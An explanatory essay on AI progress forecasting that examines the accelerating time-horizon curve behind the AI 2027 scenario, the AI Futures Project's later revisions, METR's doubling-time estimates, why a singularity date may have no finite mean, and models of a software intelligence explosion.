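The best-known AI forecast built on an accelerating curve is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, AI systems automate programming in 2027 and become superintelligent later that year. A timelines model estimates when AI could replace human programmers, and a separate takeoff forecast estimates how fast AI would progress after that.

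AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* lists a series of milestones in AI research ability. For each gap between milestones, the forecasters estimate, largely by judgement, how long people would need to close it without AI and how much AI would speed up the work at the start and end of the gap. If people alone would need four years and AI makes the work ten times as fast on average, the gap takes about five months.

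### The curve behind AI 2027

The timelines model extrapolates METR's time horizon to a length at which AI could do programmers' jobs. In some simulations the horizon grows exponentially, and in others it grows super-exponentially, meaning each doubling takes less time than the last.

Suppose the first doubling of the horizon takes five months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The doubling times, 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + …, add up to 50 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in a little over four years. A 10 per cent reduction per doubling corresponds to a growth exponent p of about 1.15. If each doubling takes only 5 per cent less time, the horizon becomes infinite after 100 months.

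The next table shows how long the horizon takes to reach one working month (167 hours) from three starting points. The first doubling takes five months in every case.

| Horizon today | Exponential growth | Each doubling 10% shorter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 37 months | 27 months |
| 1 minute | 66 months | 38 months |
| 1 second | 96 months | 43 months |

On the accelerating curve, cutting today's horizon from an hour to a second delays the result by only 16 months. The measured ability of current AI systems has little effect on the forecast, because the curve's shape makes it reach infinity by month 50.

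In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the blogger and computational physicist titotal argued that the forecast's dates depended mostly on the form of the curve and little on the data. Eli Lifland of AI Futures had released an updated model in June 2025, shortly before the critique appeared, but titotal thought that most of the objections still applied. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response by another blogger, accepts much of the critique. Its author had already found the accelerating curve suspicious while experimenting with the simulation, and had set that curve's probability to about zero.

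The AI 2027 team defended publishing the least bad model they could build. Publishing it made their reasoning transparent and let critics such as titotal check it. That is a good reason to publish a model, but not to trust its dates. There is also a theoretical case for some acceleration, since a time horizon can become infinite if an AI system stops making mistakes. But that argument doesn't determine how much shorter each doubling should be than the last, and the date depends on that number.

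### How the dates moved

AI Futures replaced the model in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model. The forecasters use the time horizon to estimate how much effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) AI needs to automate programming. After that point in the model, AI systems also become better than people at choosing research directions, which speeds up progress further.

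The forecasts use two milestones. At the "automated coder" milestone, an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. At the "superhuman AI researcher" milestone, it would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Published | Forecast |
| --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Scenario with automated programming and superintelligence in 2027 |
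| December 2025 | Automated coder in late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median); superintelligence in 2034 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 (all the forecasters) |

The scenario's date was never the team's central estimate. Kokotajlo said after the December revision that their timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published" (The Independent, *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*).

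Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, give four reasons for the earlier dates in their April forecasts. They switched to METR's newer measurements, added new models and shortened their estimates of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 months (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon that an automated coder needs, at an 80 per cent success rate, from three years to one, a judgement prompted by how impressive he found Claude Opus 4.6. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

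By August the team had added other methods. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about how super-exponential the trend should be, which can lead to vastly different predictions.

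They prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract 1 from the uplift, so that zero means no benefit from AI, and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. For example, if engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI and the remainder doubles every six months, they will work 9 times as fast after two years. This avoids the problem of infinite horizons, but the forecasters still have to choose a threshold, and uplift is hard to measure.

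The November revision came after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from that assessment that AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, and that this puts Anthropic five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, METR's range for the total implies that AI's contribution is a factor of between 1.2 and 2.4. The update's forecast assumes that no one deliberately slows development by much.

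Progress on other measures was slower than the scenario predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress on quantitative measures at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and the two forecasters raised this to about 75 per cent in July. Both findings can be right, because this one covers progress on many measures since the scenario appeared and the other is about how much AI is now speeding up research at one company.

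A model can also predict fairly early automation without an accelerating horizon. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) rules out super-exponential growth in the horizon and assumes that AI approaches full automation of AI research without ever reaching it. Rejecting the curve behind AI 2027 therefore doesn't show that automation is many decades away. The model leaves out the later stage in which superhuman research judgement could accelerate progress, so it doesn't predict what happens after automation.

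### One record, three doubling times

Even an ordinary exponential depends on which years the analyst includes. METR's time-horizon table of January 2026 gives three doubling times for the same measure:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | about 197 days | 3.6-fold | 13-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 48-fold |
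| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 295-fold |

Extrapolating the fastest trend for two years gives a horizon more than 20 times as long as extrapolating the slowest. The doubling time is shorter in the more recent windows, which is consistent with either an accelerating curve or a trend that sped up once around 2024, perhaps because of a new training method, and then continued at a steady pace. The doubling time would keep shrinking in the first case and stay at about 89 days in the second.

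Measurements of single models are too imprecise to help much. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion*, a blog post, puts the estimate for Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings, which is about 15 months of progress at four months per doubling.

Kokotajlo's four-month doubling time lies between METR's figures for the two more recent windows. This is a reasonable compromise, but choosing it requires a judgment about which past years resemble the future.

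### Why a singularity date may have no average

For a power law with A0 = 1 and k = 0.5 a year, the singularity comes after 1/(0.5(p−1)) years:

| Growth exponent p | Years to the singularity |
| --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 20 |
| 1.05 | 40 |
| 1.01 | 200 |
| 1 or less | never |

An estimate of 1.1 with an error of 0.05 either way gives a wait of 13 to 40 years. If the error is 0.15 either way, the range runs from 8 years to never. An error in k affects the wait far less. If k is 10 per cent too low, the wait comes out only 11 per cent too long.

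This sensitivity makes the mean date useless. Suppose an analyst thinks p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.9 and 1.3. There is a 25 per cent chance that p is 1 or less, in which case there is no singularity, so the mean over all cases can't be finite. The mean over the other 75 per cent is infinite too, because it is proportional to the integral of 1/(p−1) from 1 to 1.3, which diverges because the wait grows without limit as p approaches 1.

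A computer simulation could hide this problem, since any finite sample has a finite average. The average wait is typically near 60 years with a thousand random values of p above 1, and over 100 years with a million. It rises because larger samples include values closer to 1, so running more simulations makes the average less informative.

The same thing happens whenever the probability density of p is positive at 1. The median doesn't have this problem. In the example, it is about 13 years if there is a singularity, and 20 years over all cases, counting "never" as later than any date. Forecasters should therefore report the median together with the probability of "never". If that probability is above 50 per cent, the median over all cases is "never".

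These probabilities still assume a power law. Economists call exponential growth a knife-edge case because a randomly chosen exponent is almost certain not to be exactly 1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* responds that this conclusion then depends mostly on the assumed functional form. An analyst who also gives some probability to A log A must allow for growth that is faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time, which no value of p can represent.

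### How fast and how far a software explosion could go

Davidson and Houlden forecast the amount of progress instead of a singularity date. They simulate what happens after AI automates AI research, holding computing power fixed, and draw three main parameters at random from these ranges:

| Parameter | Range | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
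| Return to research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace | about 10 years |

They conclude that a software explosion would probably (about 60 per cent) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. They put the chance of more than ten years of progress within a year at about 20 per cent. A year of progress is the combined gain from better software and more computing power in a recent year, about a tenfold increase in efficiency.

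A simplified version of the calculation shows which parameters affect the result most. The table gives how many years of progress would occur in the first year if software accounted for half of recent progress, λ is 0.6 and software has no ceiling.

| Initial speed-up | r = 0.4 | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r = 3.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 6.1 |
| 8 times | 1.1 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 11 | infinite after 3 months |
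| 32 times | 1.7 | 4.0 | 16 | infinite after 3 months | infinite after 3 weeks |

If all values in the two ranges are equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the chance of at least three years of progress in the first year is about 58 per cent, close to the published figure. Fixing r, the return to research, at 0.4 changes this chance to zero, and fixing it at 3.6 changes it to almost 100 per cent. Fixing the initial speed-up at 2 gives 6 per cent, and fixing it at 32 gives 82 per cent. The return to research therefore has the largest effect, followed closely by the initial speed-up.

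The distance to the limits has little effect on whether three years of progress fit into one, since even the nearest limit is six years of progress away. It matters much more for gains of ten years or more, and it is the least certain of the three estimates. In the discussion of the paper, one of its authors called the estimates of these limits "especially speculative" and agreed that the range should be much wider. A wider range would put more probability on very large explosions, so the 20 per cent figure may be too low.

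### Large speed-ups without a runaway loop

In the column for r = 0.7, progress slows from the first day, but the first year can still bring four years of progress. *Full automation of AI R&D probably yields a large speed-up*, a technical note on the Alignment Forum, argues that such a result is likely. With its author's median values for the other parameters and r at 0.7, the first year after full automation brings 3.5 years of progress, even if computing power doesn't grow.

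The simplified model reaches the same figure if automation initially makes software progress about 23 times as fast. The pace then falls by about 16 per cent with each doubling of efficiency. By the end of the year, after more than eleven doublings, software is improving only about three times as fast as it did before automation.

The note also gives a reason why 3.5 years may be too high. AI will have sped up research before fully automating it, so researchers will already have used up some of the easy gains. Comparing the fully automated researchers with the AI systems of eight months earlier, instead of with people alone, lowers the figure to about 2.5 years. In a run of the AI Futures Model that narrowly misses a runaway loop, the first year brings a little over two years of progress.

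These calculations describe a temporary speed-up, but part of it can last if computing power keeps growing after automation. In *Speed-up calculator*, Davidson credits the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt with the point that automation speeds up progress even without a software explosion. The calculator combines two effects: the AI workforce grows faster than the human one did because it grows with computing power, and better software makes each AI researcher more productive. The second effect follows the earlier formula for feedback too weak to sustain itself, multiplying the pace of progress by 1/(1 − r_cog), where r_cog is the return to AI labour alone.

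In an example from the discussion of the Alignment Forum note, labour and computing power count equally and have grown at the same rate, and automation doubles the growth rate of labour. This makes software progress 1.5 times as fast. If r_cog is 0.5, feedback doubles that, making software progress 3 times as fast. If software accounts for half of AI progress and computing power for the other half, total progress becomes twice as fast. Under Davidson's quick best guesses, software progress becomes 3.3 times as fast and total progress 2.1 times as fast.

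One commenter on the note doubts that automation would bring any speed-up. Current AI systems learn new skills deeply only when developers train a new version, so thinking quickly may not help with research that requires a long series of new skills. The note's author replies that AI able to automate everything within the present approach would probably find ways around this problem. Neither has direct evidence, because no company has fully automated its research. The author also warns that growth in computing power may have slowed by the time research is automated, in which case a threefold speed-up would start from a slower pace.

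### What the data can support

Fitted curves are most useful over short periods, when different equations still give similar answers. Suppose a time horizon now doubles in four months. The table compares its growth if that pace continues with its growth if each doubling is 10 per cent shorter than the one before:

| Time from now | Exponential growth | Each doubling 10% shorter |
| --- | --- | --- |
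| 1 year | 8-fold | 10-fold |
| 2 years | 64-fold | 415-fold |
| 3 years | 512-fold | 3.8 million-fold |
| 3 years and 4 months | 1,024-fold | infinite |

Choosing the wrong form of curve is therefore fairly unlikely to spoil a one-year forecast, though a change in pace still could. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would rise from about 5 hours to about 24 by December. Six weeks later, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours.

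The same table shows why one more year of data would not settle which form the growth takes. The two curves differ by about 30 per cent after a year, while the uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 alone spans a factor of 13. Forecasters could still write down both curves in advance and compare them with the horizons of later models, if METR can measure horizons that long. This would be a fairer test than choosing a curve after seeing the data.

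Models can also support conditional statements. Two examples are the six-year wait for a singularity in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues and the threshold of a 15 per cent gain in research effort per ECI point. Researchers can use these to see what would follow from certain measurements, even if the present estimates are wrong. Ranking parameters by their effect on a forecast is useful for the same reason. Davidson and Houlden's ranges imply that better evidence on r and the initial speed-up would narrow a forecast of the first year far more than better evidence on the ultimate limits of software.

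Forecasters can't use a fit to past growth to estimate the probability that AI progress will run away, because that depends on feedback that the data barely cover. The fit also can't show where growth would stop, and a fit that finds steady growth doesn't prove safety. METR researchers list several bottlenecks that could end an acceleration early, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Roodman's median date of 2047 and AI Futures' dates are therefore best read as results of particular assumptions, which a reader can change before rerunning the models.
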